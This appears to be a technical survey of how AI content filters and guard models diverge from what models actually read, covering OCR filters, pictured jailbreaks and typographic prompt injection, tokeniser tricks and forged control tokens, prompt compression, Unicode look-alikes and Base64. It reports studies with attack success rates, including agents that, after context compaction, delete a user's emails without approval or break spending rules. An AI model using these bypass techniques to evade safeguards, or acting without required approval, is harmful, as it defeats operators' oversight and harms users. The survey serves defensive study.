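Operators often check the words in screenshots, receipts and memes with an existing text filter. OCR extracts the text, and a word list or guard model checks it. But the vision-language model receives the image itself, so, as with speech transcripts, the text the filter checks can differ from what the model reads.

A user may submit an image of a request that the model would refuse if it were typed. Someone else may also plant instructions in an image of an invoice or web page, an attack that researchers call typographic prompt injection. The model has to recognise that the user's request is harmful, but it has to treat injected instructions as content to read rather than follow, even when they look harmless.

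### Locating, recognising and ordering text

Traditional OCR uses one program to find the text and another to identify the characters, as Wei, Sun and Li explain in *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025). Newer end-to-end systems produce the text from the whole picture in one pass, much as a vision-language model does.

A pipeline engine first draws boxes around areas that look like text. It reads only what is inside the boxes, so any words it overlooks are missing from the transcript. In tests by Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, the OCR system MinerU treated a whole page as a single box and scored under 10%. Davison (2026) reports in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* that the security company DeepKeep found OCR scanners failed to read skewed text that vision-language models could still read. The article gives no success rates, and DeepKeep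 has a commercial interest in the finding.

Next the engine identifies the characters in each box. Pipeline engines do this mostly by shape, while end-to-end systems also use which words are likely. Liang and colleagues tested this on pages of random letters, where knowing the language doesn't help. The pipeline engine PaddleOCR-v5 got 89.5% right, 4.9 points less than on ordinary text. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL 7B lost 51.2 points, and DeepSeek-OCR lost 68.2 at its strongest compression.

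An OCR engine that guesses likely words can help or harm a filter. DeepSeek-OCR turned "ayreadl" into "already". If an engine transcribes letters exactly, a word list applied to its output would miss a word scrambled this way, although the vision-language model may well understand it. An engine that corrects spelling would let the filter catch the word, but it may also replace an unusual name or an account code with something more likely, so the filter checks text that isn't in the image.

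Finally, the engine puts the pieces in order. Suppose a flyer has two columns, with "send the" above "report" on the left and "money" above "today" on the right. The text begins "send the money" when read across and "send the report" when read down. A filter that searches for "send the money" finds it only if the engine reads across, and the vision-language model may read the text in the other order.

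### Layouts that weaken an OCR filter

In *Typo*, Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how much layout affects a check on generated images. Image generators can now write whole posters and manuals, and their operators may want to scan each picture before the user receives it. Such a check is needed. In a preliminary test with 400 harmful requests, a Gemini image model complied 43.8 percentage points more often when asked for a picture of the text than when asked for the text alone.

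In the main test, the researchers got GPT-Image-2 to produce pictures of harmful instructions, extracted the words with the OCR engine EasyOCR and passed them to the guard model Llama Guard. With an ordinary layout, 9% of the pictures got through. The researchers also tried four unusual layouts that people could still read, and 81% of the pictures got through with the most effective one. Two filters that classify the whole picture without OCR let through 95% and 78% of the attack pictures, so an OCR filter is still worth having for ordinary layouts.

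The unusual layouts defeat different parts of the filter. Mirrored and vertical text disrupt the OCR engine, and transcribing the picture in several orientations might fix this. Other pictures replaced words with emoji or hid a message in the arrangement of the lines, and more than 60% of those got through. OCR may have copied these correctly, in which case Llama Guard received the right characters but misinterpreted them. Xie and colleagues also used Llama Guard to screen their prompts while developing the attack, which may have favoured wording that it tends to pass, so a different guard model could do better.

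A filter can score well in such tests by flagging every picture with odd lettering. *SelfGuard* (2026), which presents a detector for vision-language models, controls for this by rendering harmless questions with the same changes of font, size and colour as the harmful ones. An operator testing an OCR filter needs a similar control.

### Text that people can read and models miss

People can sometimes read text in an image that a model misses. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images that each superimpose two phrases, one in thin, sharp outlines and one in soft shading. At 512 by 512 pixels, ten participants read 99.7% of the outlined phrases and 96.3% of the shaded ones. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic read at least 94% of the outlined phrases when the prompt explained the two layers. None read more than 1% of the shaded phrases.

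When İncidelen and colleagues shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines vanished and the models read 93.7% to 100% of the shaded phrases. The models can evidently read soft shading, but not when sharp lines cover it. A moderation model that receives only the full-size picture could therefore let through a message that nearly every viewer reads. Checking a small copy as well should catch this lettering, because [shrinking can reveal hidden text](#downscaling-images-and-sampling-video-frames). However, the researchers tested only one style of lettering and harmless English phrases, and they did not test a separate OCR engine.

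### Typed requests and pictured requests

A gap in the OCR filter matters most if the model follows text in images as readily as typed text. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, sent 1,000 harmful prompts to four models, as typed text and as images of black text on a white background in twelve font sizes. They switched off the providers' guardrails, so the results reflect the models' own refusals.

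| Model | Typed text | Picture, most effective size | Picture, smallest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% | 1.2% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 75.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% | 23.9% |

Typed text was clearly the stronger attack on GPT-4o and Claude, and about equally strong on Qwen3-VL. Once the letters were large enough to read, making them larger changed little. Heavy blur lowered the attack success rate on every model. Tilting the picture by 30 degrees roughly halved that rate on three models but had no effect on GPT-4o.

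Balakrishnan and colleagues also looked for a measure that predicts which pictures will work. They used networks that turn pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers, I and T, and computed the distance

d = ‖ I/‖I‖ − T/‖T‖ ‖,

which is small when the network treats the picture and the typed words as similar. Across the twelve sizes, a smaller distance went with more successful attacks, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93. But each correlation rests on only twelve points, and the success rates barely change above the smallest few sizes. The distance may measure little more than legibility.

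### Giving the model the OCR text too

In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) studied typographic prompt injection against closed models. A user asked a question about a scanned document to which an attacker had added a line of text, meant to make the model call a tool. The attack counted as a success only if the model called the exact tool with the exact details the attacker wanted. A program revised the line in response to the model's answers, and the attack succeeded on 47% of documents with both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and on 85% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Faint alterations optimised on open models succeeded at most 10% of the time on any model in this test, so legible text is currently the more practical threat to a closed model.

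The researchers then applied several defences to the attack pictures. In the three that use OCR, GPT-5-mini transcribed the document, and the main model received both the transcript and the picture.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Instruction to treat text in pictures as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Filtered OCR text | 38% | 19% | 46% |
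| Filtered OCR text and a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Complete OCR text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Filtering alone did worst of the three because it cleaned only the transcript. GPT-5-mini left out any instructions it recognised as injected, but the attacker's line was still in the picture. Adding a warning not to follow instructions that appear only in the picture made better use of the difference between the picture and the transcript. Marking the complete transcript as untrusted had the lowest average, perhaps because it doesn't depend on GPT-5-mini recognising the attack.

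The wording of the instructions probably accounts for much of the benefit, since an instruction without OCR brought Claude to 11% and Gemini to 14%. Each figure comes from 100 documents, so the difference between 3% and 6% on Claude could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues did not adapt the attack to any of the defences, and an adaptive attack would probably do better. Even 21% is far too high for an agent that can move money without asking the user.

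Replacing the picture with its transcript would give the filter and the model the same input, but it can make injected instructions more effective. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels* compares images with transcripts on Qwen3-VL-8B, using two kinds of injected command. The model carried out the commands in 1.1% of cases when it received page images, in 41.8% when it received OCR transcripts of the same pages, despite the recognition errors, and in 71.0% when it received the original text. An operator who replaces pictures with transcripts therefore needs a strong text filter as well as the untrusted label.

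Another option is to stop the model from reading text in pictures. *Dyslexify* (2025) does this for CLIP, a network that matches pictures with descriptions, by suppressing the parts that respond to lettering. CLIP's accuracy at recognising words fell by 8 to 30 percentage points. This could suit a system that sorts photographs of objects, but not one that processes invoices.

### Text turned into images to save tokens

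Some systems turn text into images to reduce computation. A picture of a page can take fewer tokens than its words, and a language model's computation on a long input grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens. DeepSeek-OCR cuts a page image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 4,096 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, then merges them sixteenfold into 256 tokens. For a page with 2,000 text tokens, that is almost eightfold compression. Wei and colleagues recovered about 97% of the text when compression was below tenfold, and about 60% at twentyfold.

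With stronger compression, more of the decoder's output is guesswork. When Liang and colleagues replaced key words with absurd but similar-looking ones, accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points with each page compressed to 256 tokens and by 11.2 points with each page compressed to 64. A check on the original text can therefore approve wording that differs from what the model works from.

The fix depends on which component answers the question. *LatentPress* (2026) describes a two-stage design in which DeepSeek-OCR turns the page images back into text and a text-only model answers. A filter between the two stages receives exactly what the answering model receives. If a vision-language model answers directly from the image tokens, there is no intermediate text to check, so the operator has to filter the original text before rendering it or run OCR on the page.

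Low resolution can also weaken a model's own refusals. Song, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, rendered 770 harmful requests as images at nine resolutions and tested ten models. The models could not read the requests at the lowest resolutions, and at the highest they usually refused about as often as with typed text. Compliance rose sharply at the resolutions in between. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every typed request but complied with 42.9% at its worst resolution, where it could still transcribe 92% of the characters.

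An OCR filter offers little help at those resolutions. A separate OCR engine got only 67.7% of the characters right, while the models got between 78% and 98%. If the errors had affected each letter independently, the engine would have read only about 14% of five-letter words correctly (0.677⁵). It got 65.9% of all words right, which suggests that it missed whole lines or passages. Matching that tolerates a few wrong letters would not recover the missing text.

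Song and colleagues suggest that deciphering hard-to-read text leaves a model with less capacity to check it for harm. They padded the small images with blank space to use as many tokens as the sharp ones, and Qwen3-VL still complied with 69.4% of the requests, so a shortage of tokens was not the cause. When the page was hard to read, classifiers applied to the model's internal values detected harmful content later in its processing. This is consistent with poor legibility delaying the model's recognition of harm, but safety training that included few poor-quality pages might produce the same pattern.

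Their remedy makes the model transcribe the page, judge the transcript and then answer. On Qwen3-VL, this cut compliance from 67.4% to about 4%. It caused no false refusals on 300 harmless documents and improved the answers. It also doubled the average output length, which offsets part of the saving from compression.

### When protection carries over to page images

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave opposite results in two of these studies. Typed text was the stronger attack with the prompts from Balakrishnan and colleagues, while text in images was stronger with those from Song and colleagues. *Render Before Reading* suggests that both can happen because models follow instructions in images less readily but also refuse harmful content in images less often. Which effect is larger may depend on the prompt and how the text is rendered.

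Injected commands do not usually need to get past a refusal, so they should succeed less often in page images, where models are less likely to follow instructions than in text. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels* tested this on 191 documents with six models. The injected command told the model to add a line to its answer, change the format or replace the answer with a fixed phrase. The table gives success rates for four of the models, first with text and then with page images.

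| Model | Add a line | Change the format | Replace the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% → 0% | 5.1% → 0% | 0.9% → 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% → 0% | 72.1% → 0% | 29.5% → 1.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% → 47.3% | 97.9% → 59.8% | 30.6% → 0.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% → 5.0% | 71.7% → 11.4% | 98.7% → 78.0% |

Only Haiku's results look like protection that carried over from text, because it ignored nearly all typed commands. GPT-5-nano obeyed most typed commands to add a line or change the format, so its perfect scores on images must have another cause. Qwen resisted two of the commands in images but not the third, so a test with only one kind of command would have misrepresented its safety.

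*Render Before Reading* traces the difference to training, because companies teach models to follow instructions mainly with typed examples. In one open model, Qwen3.5-9B, this training raised the success rate of typed injections from 2.4% to 69.0%, but raised the rate for injections in images only from 0% to 4.8%. When the researchers trained three models on harmless instructions in images, injections in images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. Companies that train models to operate computer screens may unintentionally remove the models' resistance to these injections.

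Gemini could transcribe more than 90% of the pictured commands to add a line or change the format, but it carried out only 38% and 58% of them, respectively, on the same documents. Failure to read the text therefore doesn't explain why it did not carry out the rest. When the user permitted such operations, it carried out all of them. An assistant that tells the model to follow the directions in a form could give an attacker's commands the same permission.

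The protection also shrinks when attackers can try again. With up to eight wordings, the advantage of images almost disappeared for Qwen, and for Gemini on the first two commands, though it remained for GPT-5-nano. *Render Before Reading* pooled the attacks found by two automated methods and by seven experts who spent 144 hours searching. For Claude Haiku 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 97.6% of cases with text and 9.5% with images. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the rate fell only from 100% to 97.8%.

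An operator who detects an injected command in a page image should paint over the words before the encoder processes the image. Blocking Qwen's access to the command's tokens stopped the command completely in text, but blocking the tokens at the command's position in an image only lowered the success rate of commands to add a line from 53.1% to 46.9%. The encoder had already spread the command across the rest of the page.

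## Tokenisation and prompt compression: one text, two readings

Typed text needs no OCR or speech recognition, so the check and the model start from the same characters. But language models process tokens, and two models can split the same sentence into different tokens. Some systems also shorten the text after the check has approved it.

### How three tokenisers split a word

A tokeniser cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. Three methods are common:

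- Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts from single characters. In training, it repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new piece and records the merge as a rule. To split a new word, it applies these rules in the order in which it learned them.
- WordPiece also builds its vocabulary by merging, but it chooses the merges that most improve a statistical model of the text. It splits a new word from left to right and takes the longest piece it knows each time.
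- Unigram starts with a very large vocabulary and removes the pieces it can most easily do without. Every remaining piece has a probability, and Unigram chooses the split whose probabilities have the highest product.

Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025), in *The TokenBreak Attack*, compare the three methods on the word "instructions" with a stray f in front.

| Tokeniser | "instructions" | "finstructions" |
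|---|---|---|
| BPE | One token | fin, struct, ions |
| WordPiece | One token | fins, truct, ions |
| Unigram | One token | Keeps "instruction" whole |

When BPE splits "finstructions", its earlier rules put the letters "in" into "fin", so later rules can't use them to build "instructions". WordPiece takes "fins" because it is the longest piece that fits at the start, then splits what is left. Unigram compares the probabilities of complete splits. Suppose "f", "instruction" and "s" have probabilities of 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50. Their product is 1 in 50 million. If "fin", "struct" and "ions" each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, their product is 1 in a trillion, so Unigram chooses the first split, which keeps "instruction" whole.

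### A stray letter that hides a word from a check

Evans and his colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer found that adding a letter could get a prompt past a classifier while the language model behind it still interpreted the text correctly. TechRadar's *This cyberattack lets hackers crack AI models* gives the example of a spam filter that catches "lottery" but may miss "slottery". If the filter has learned to treat the token "lottery" as a sign of spam, the extra letter can remove that token.

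Evans and colleagues tested many prompt-injection, toxicity and spam classifiers from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They could predict from a classifier's family whether the method would work. It worked on BERT and DistilBERT, which use WordPiece, and on RoBERTa, which uses BPE, but not on DeBERTa-v2 or DeBERTa-v3, which use Unigram. They also showed a BPE-based classifier catching three prompts but missing the altered versions. The language model responded to both versions in the same way, although none of the prompts led it to do anything harmful.

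HiddenLayer therefore advises companies to choose classifiers with Unigram tokenisers. It sells a product that identifies a model's family, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. The evidence is a correlation, and every Unigram classifier on HiddenLayer's list belongs to the DeBERTa family, which also differs from the others in design and training. A cleaner test would be to train the same network on the same data with each of the three tokenisers.

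The main models' behaviour suggests that training matters too. BPE is pervasive in current language models, as Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) note in *Adversarial Tokenization*, and these models often understand misspelt words. A network can evidently learn that "fin", "struct" and "ions" stand for "instructions" if its training data contain enough misspellings. The small classifiers probably had too few examples to learn this, and with Unigram they did not need to. Adding misspelt copies to the training data should therefore help a BPE or WordPiece classifier. A Unigram classifier may need them too, because a typo in the middle of a word leaves no intact word for any tokeniser to find.

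The tokens still contain the whole text, unlike a speech transcript, which loses some of the original audio. The check therefore has the full text but misclassifies it, an error that better training can correct.

### Unusual splits of unchanged text

The word "tokenization" has 12 letters, with 11 gaps between them where a tokeniser could cut. That allows at most 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways to split the word, and fewer in practice because every piece has to be in the vocabulary. Llama 3's tokeniser normally splits it into "token" and "ization", although "token", "iza" and "tion" would be equally valid.

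Models can often understand text split into tokens in ways they did not encounter in training. Geh and colleagues gave three open models multiple-choice questions in unusual splits, and accuracy fell only gradually as the splits moved further from the normal one. Refusals were more fragile. The researchers searched for splits that made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, without changing the text itself. On AdvBench, a standard set of such requests, Llama 3's average score rose from 0.023 to 0.275, where 0 means refusal and 1 means a full and relevant answer.

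They then gave the same splits to two guard models. LlamaGuard uses Llama 3's tokeniser, and ShieldGemma uses Gemma 2's. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each guard model labelled safe, first with the normal split and then with the unusual one.

| Set of harmful requests | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.27% → 16.15% | 53.27% → 63.27% |
| Malicious | 9.00% → 16.00% | 79.00% → 86.00% |
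| Masterkey | 33.33% → 55.56% | 80.00% → 86.67% |

LlamaGuard missed five times as many AdvBench requests as it did with the normal split. The Masterkey percentages fit a set of only 45 requests, so the increase there is ten missed requests. ShieldGemma missed most requests even with the normal split, which is a much bigger problem than tokenisation. Geh and colleagues chose the splits to influence the chat models, so splits chosen to fool the guard models as well could do more damage.

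Using the same tokeniser for the guard model and the main model does not solve this problem, because both receive the same unusual tokens. Geh and colleagues hypothesise that pretraining uses enough text to teach a model what many different splits mean, while safety training uses too little to cover them. If so, developers would have to include safety in pretraining. An operator can deal with the problem more easily by controlling who chooses the tokens.

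Most senders cannot choose the tokens a model receives. Chatbot users and people who plant instructions in web pages supply text, which the service's own tokeniser then splits. People who run an open model on their own computers can choose the tokens, but they can also switch off the guard model. The risk is greatest in services that accept lists of token numbers, a format some customers need for fine-tuning or computing embeddings. An internal system may have the same weakness if one program tokenises the text and another runs the model.

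Such a service can turn the tokens back into text and tokenise it again before the check and the model receive it. Geh and colleagues consider this a complete solution only if no two tokens have the same text. Gemma 2 has 8,381 pairs that do, and Llama 3 has 309,862, so the conversion may replace a token the sender chose deliberately with another that has the same text. This matters little for a safety check, because the model still receives text split in the normal way. A more serious risk is that the second tokenisation turns ordinary characters into control tokens.

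### Text that becomes a control token

A chat model receives the whole conversation as a single list of token numbers. Control tokens are reserved numbers that mark, for example, where a speaker's turn begins or which text came from a tool. For open models, the strings that stand for these tokens are public. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) explain in *Nameless Tokenization* that the tokeniser normally converts such a string into the control token wherever it occurs, even inside a user's message or a retrieved document. A text filter may let the string through as a few odd characters, while the model receives what looks like a genuine new turn.

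Yang and colleagues examined 256 tokenisers from widely downloaded chat models and could forge control tokens in every one. Tokenisers have a setting meant to prevent this, but 145 (56.6%) remained vulnerable with it on. The setting covers only tokens the developer has registered as special, and many developers had not registered the markers for tool calls and reasoning. With the setting on, 84.7% of Qwen's tokenisers were still vulnerable, compared with none of Meta's, Google's or OpenAI's.

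Their defence gives control tokens a number but no spelling. It works in three steps:

1. The software fills the conversation template with placeholders instead of messages.
2. It converts the markers that the template itself contains directly into control tokens.
3. It tokenises everything else with a copy of the tokeniser that has lost the table linking strings to control tokens.

This copy never produces a control token, whatever text it is given. The operator doesn't need a list of forbidden strings or a new model, and ordinary prompts produce the same tokens as before. Deleting the marker strings from messages also prevents forgery, but it damages legitimate text, such as a programmer's question about a chat template. On 200 tasks that involved such strings, models were right 59.9% of the time with nameless tokens and 2.2% with deletion.

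Preventing forgery stops only part of the attack. Yang and colleagues put the same instruction into untrusted text in different ways and counted how often five open models produced the requested output.

| How the instruction appears | Standard tokeniser | Nameless tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Without a marker | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| In a forged user turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| In a forged system message | 46.9% | 68.0% |
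| In a forged tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |

Forged user turns still usually worked because text that resembles a turn boundary is enough to influence these models. Forged system messages worked more often than before. The improvement for tool results came almost entirely from one model, Qwen3.8-27B.

Nameless tokens helped more when the system message told the model to treat the user's text as data. On Llama 3.1 8B, this instruction reduced the success rate of unmarked injections to 4.1%, but forged user turns still succeeded 98.3% of the time. Adding nameless tokens reduced the forged turns' success rate to 50.0%. The defence adds almost no overhead, so developers have little reason not to adopt it, but they still need other defences. It also does not protect a service that accepts token numbers from its callers.

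### Counting characters per token

A tokeniser can also help to detect disguised text. Common words often have a token of their own, whereas text in a cipher or an encoding such as Base64 rarely matches long entries in the vocabulary and breaks into short pieces. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, therefore flag a prompt when

number of characters / number of tokens < threshold.

For example, an English passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokeniser, or 4.79 characters per token. After a letter-shifting cipher, it takes 294 tokens, or 2.09 characters per token. The detector's threshold for this tokeniser is 2.92, so it passes the original and flags the enciphered version.

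Zychlinski and Kainan tested about 20,000 English prompts, each in its original form and in five disguises. Accuracy was between 99.7% and 99.9% with four tokenisers, although they had chosen the thresholds using the same prompts. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, accuracy was 99.6% on four of the five disguises, which suggests that the same ordinary prompts caused most of the errors each time. Half of the prompts in each of these comparisons were ordinary, so probably about 0.8% of ordinary prompts triggered false alarms.

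The rate could be much higher for other kinds of legitimate text. Account numbers, serial numbers, file hashes and compact program code also tend to break into short tokens. So does text in some languages. *Lost in Compression* reports that the same content takes 1.3 to 1.8 times as many tokens in most other languages as in English. A translation of the example passage with the same number of characters but 1.8 times as many tokens would have 2.66 characters per token, and the detector would flag it.

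Chinese and Arabic cause particular trouble, so Zychlinski and Kainan propose also running GPT-2's older tokeniser. It often splits one Chinese character into several tokens, each of which decodes to at least one character by itself. The decoded pieces therefore add up to more characters than the text contains, which rarely happens with English. The operator can use this difference to avoid flagging ordinary Chinese or Arabic. But it does not help with ordinary Latin-script text that happens to use many tokens, and Zychlinski and Kainan did not test disguised Chinese or Arabic.

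Averaging over a whole prompt can hide a short encoded passage, so they also propose applying the threshold to a few tokens at a time. This makes false alarms more likely, since a single order number in an ordinary message may trigger one. The detector also misses the kind of stray letters HiddenLayer tested, because splitting one word of the example passage into three tokens would lower the passage's average only from 4.79 to 4.72.

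A low score shows that text is unusual, not that it is harmful. An operator should therefore send flagged prompts to a stronger check instead of blocking them, as long as the stronger check [can read encoded text](#unicode-variants-and-encoded-text-what-a-guard-model-can-read).

### When a small model deletes words

Long prompts are slow and expensive to process, so some systems compress them first. *CompressionAttack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hard compression, which deletes tokens, from soft compression, which replaces the text with lists of numbers. LLMLingua, a popular tool for hard compression, uses a small language model to estimate how important each token is. *Prompt Compression in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) explains that LLMLingua-2 treats choosing which tokens to keep as a classification task.

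One common measure of importance is how surprising a token is,

surprise = −log₂ p(token, given the text before it).

A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 has about 10 bits. The compressor deletes the least surprising tokens first. This usually removes words readers don't need, but deleting short, predictable words can also reverse a sentence's meaning. Suppose a bank's rule is "Do not approve transfers to new accounts without a call". If the compressor deletes "Do", "not", "to" and "a", the model receives "approve transfers new accounts without call".

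A check that runs before compression approves the original rule and never receives the altered one. A check that runs after compression receives the same words as the model, but in broken sentences unlike its training data. The safest arrangement is to check both versions and exclude rules from compression. Liu and colleagues also found that small edits to a document can influence what the compressor deletes, so an operator cannot assume these errors are purely random.

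*Control Under Compression* (Hou and Yang, 2026) measured the effect of compressing AI agents' standing instructions, some of which contained rules on refunds, access rights and exports of personal data. A task counted as a success only if the agent reached the right result and followed the rules.

| Instructions kept | LLMLingua | Keeping selected sections whole |
|---|---|---|
| All (no compression) | 93.8% | 93.8% |
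| Three-quarters | Not tested | 92.4% |
| Half | 10.0% | 67.9% |
| One quarter | 0% | 20.4% |

Most failures were failed tool calls or replies the software could not interpret, so the figures measure broken agents more than harmful ones. Hou and Yang also tested LLMLingua in only one configuration, with GPT-2, an old and small model, as its scoring model. But both methods had the same target length, so the comparison still shows that the choice of what to delete matters as much as the amount.

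Soft compression can weaken a model's refusals more directly. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) converted entire requests into lists of numbers before passing them to open models. Llama 3.1 8B refused 96.15% of harmful requests as text but 36.54% after compression. Mistral 7B v0.2's refusal rate fell from 62.82% to 10.9%, while Llama 2 7B's fell less, from 97.44% to 85.9%. The models refused almost no harmless requests in either form.

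In the models Nguyen and Lin examined more closely, compression greatly weakened an internal signal associated with refusal. They argue that developers train the compression encoders to preserve a text's meaning, which may not preserve the features that trigger a refusal. Adding a correction to the compressed request brought refusals back to nearly their original level.

The test is harsher than normal use, because most such systems compress only long documents and leave the user's question as text. An operator who compresses whole requests needs to run the text filter on the original, since the filter cannot read the lists of numbers that compression produces. The filter also matters more in this setup, because it has to stop requests that the model would have refused if it had received them as text.

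However, compression may be useful as part of a safety check. *SecurityLingua* (2025) proposes deleting the distracting text that people add to a harmful request, so that the intention behind the request is easier to recognise.

### Summaries that leave out the rules

When an agent works for hours, its history eventually fills the available space, and the software replaces older messages with a summary. This is called compaction. In an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until instructed. The agent obeyed at first, but the summary left out the instruction to wait. When the user asked it to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval.

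An agent can often recover lost details of its task by rereading its files, but a rule may exist only in the conversation. In tests reported in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine tasks that each involved a request forbidden by an earlier rule. None of the models broke a rule while the full history was available. After compaction they did so in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received a rule. Violations rose most, by 50 percentage points, for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit. They rose by only 6 points for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number.

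The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. Three agents broke the rules in 7% to 13% of runs when GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, and in 33% to 93% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, and shorter summaries were less likely to preserve the rule. The share that did fell from 88% with a 300-word limit to 23% with a 15-word limit.

Putting the rule in the system message, which the software did not summarise, prevented any increase in violations. Copying the rule back into the history after each compaction reduced violations to zero in the main test and added about 47 tokens. For an action such as a bank transfer, separate software can enforce the limit on the tool call, so the rule applies even if it is no longer in the agent's context.

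## Unicode variants and encoded text: what a guard model can read

Compression and summaries change a text after its author writes it. An author can also alter the characters in advance, so that a person or a capable model still understands the text but a guard model may not.

### Characters that look alike or stay invisible

The Unicode standard assigns each character a number, called its code point. The Latin letter a is U+0061 and the Cyrillic letter а is U+0430, but most fonts draw them identically, so a word list that contains "bank" will miss "bаnk" with a Cyrillic а. A zero-width space, U+200B, marks a place where a line may break and takes up no room, so "bank" with one in the middle looks the same but has five characters. Combining marks are separate characters, such as accents, that software draws over the letter before them.

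Normalisation is the Unicode form of canonicalisation. Unicode defines four versions, but filters mostly use NFC and NFKC. NFC splits accented characters into letters and marks, puts the marks in a fixed order and recombines them. NFKC does the same but also replaces stylistic variants with plain characters.

| Text | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| A followed by a combining ring | Å, as one character | Å, as one character |
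| Full-width Ｂａｎｋ | Unchanged | Bank |
| Gothic 𝔗 | Unchanged | T |
| "bаnk" with a Cyrillic а | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| "bank" with a zero-width space inside | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Neither form deletes accents, so "bänk" remains different from "bank". NFKC can also change what a text means, for example by turning 2⁵ into 25. An operator who wants to keep such details can give the model the original text and run the check on both the original and the normalised version. Schwarz recommends this, along with logging every character that normalisation removed and raising an alert when the two versions differ suspiciously.

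Look-alike characters need a separate table because Unicode treats them as different letters. Unicode's security standard (2026) includes such a table, which maps 6,565 characters according to paultendo's *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*. The table works character by character, so it misses pairs such as "rn", which resembles "m".

A longer table is not always better. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) compared the Unicode list with a hand-picked table of 47 pairs, using each to clean text before it went to detectors of AI-written text. The full list removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, and the short table removed 61.8%. But the full list changed 15% of unaltered documents, compared with 3% for the short table, and caused four of nine detectors to misclassify more human-written text as AI-written. The short table caused no additional false positives, and when the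 attack had changed only letters, it brought detection close to its normal level.

Zero-width characters were easier to deal with. Inserting them made one detector label 98.5% of human-written documents as AI-written. Removing them brought the rate back to 1.0% and restored 97% of documents exactly. But *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) warns against deleting every zero-width character, because some Indic scripts and emoji made of several joined symbols need them. It recommends filtering only the patterns that hide text.

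*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) found that normalising a detector's training data removed altered examples the detector could have learned from. The final detector is trained on raw text and normalises text only when judging it.

### Tests on six guard systems

*Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 kinds of character change on six systems that detect prompt injections, jailbreaks or both, using 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks. The changes included look-alikes, accents, zero-width characters, full-width letters and text hidden entirely in invisible characters. The table compares the share of attacks each system missed before the changes with the average share it missed afterwards.

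| System | Injections missed | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 0.9% → 88.0% | 0% → 91.7% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.2% → 70.4% | 0% → 73.1% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41.1% → 72.0% | 10.3% → 60.2% |
| Protect AI v1 | 61.7% → 77.3% | 1.3% → 51.4% |
| Protect AI v2 | 15.9% → 20.3% | Not tested |
| Nvidia NeMo Guard | Not tested | 12.8% → 72.5% |

Both Protect AI systems build on the same DeBERTa-v3 network, so the second version's lower miss rate probably comes from better training. If so, a classifier's training matters as well as its tokeniser, which HiddenLayer recommends as the basis for choosing one.

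One method, which hides text in invisible characters attached to emoji, got past every system every time, including the second version. The other 11 methods must have got past the second version about 13% of the time on average, less often than unaltered injections did. The odd characters may have made it more likely to flag the text. Hackett and colleagues did not test harmless text with the same changes, so some systems may have flagged anything unusual, which would also block a customer whose name has accents.

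These figures cover only the guard's classifications. The model behind the guard may also be unable to use a text that no guard can read. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, models almost never followed instructions hidden in invisible characters unless they received a hint or could run code. Hackett and colleagues acknowledge that they need better measurements of how well altered prompts still work.

### Base64 and the reach of safety training

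Base64 takes three bytes (24 bits), divides them into four groups of six bits and writes each group as one of 64 characters. The word "cat" becomes "Y2F0". With a space in front, the same word becomes "IGNhdA==", because the letters now fall into different groups. A word list would therefore need several encoded forms of every word.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the usual explanation for why encoded requests get past a model's refusals, which it calls mismatched generalisation. A model learns to read Base64 in pretraining, but its safety training probably contains few or no encoded requests, so it can follow one without having learned to refuse it. Geh and colleagues later applied the same reasoning to unusual token splits.

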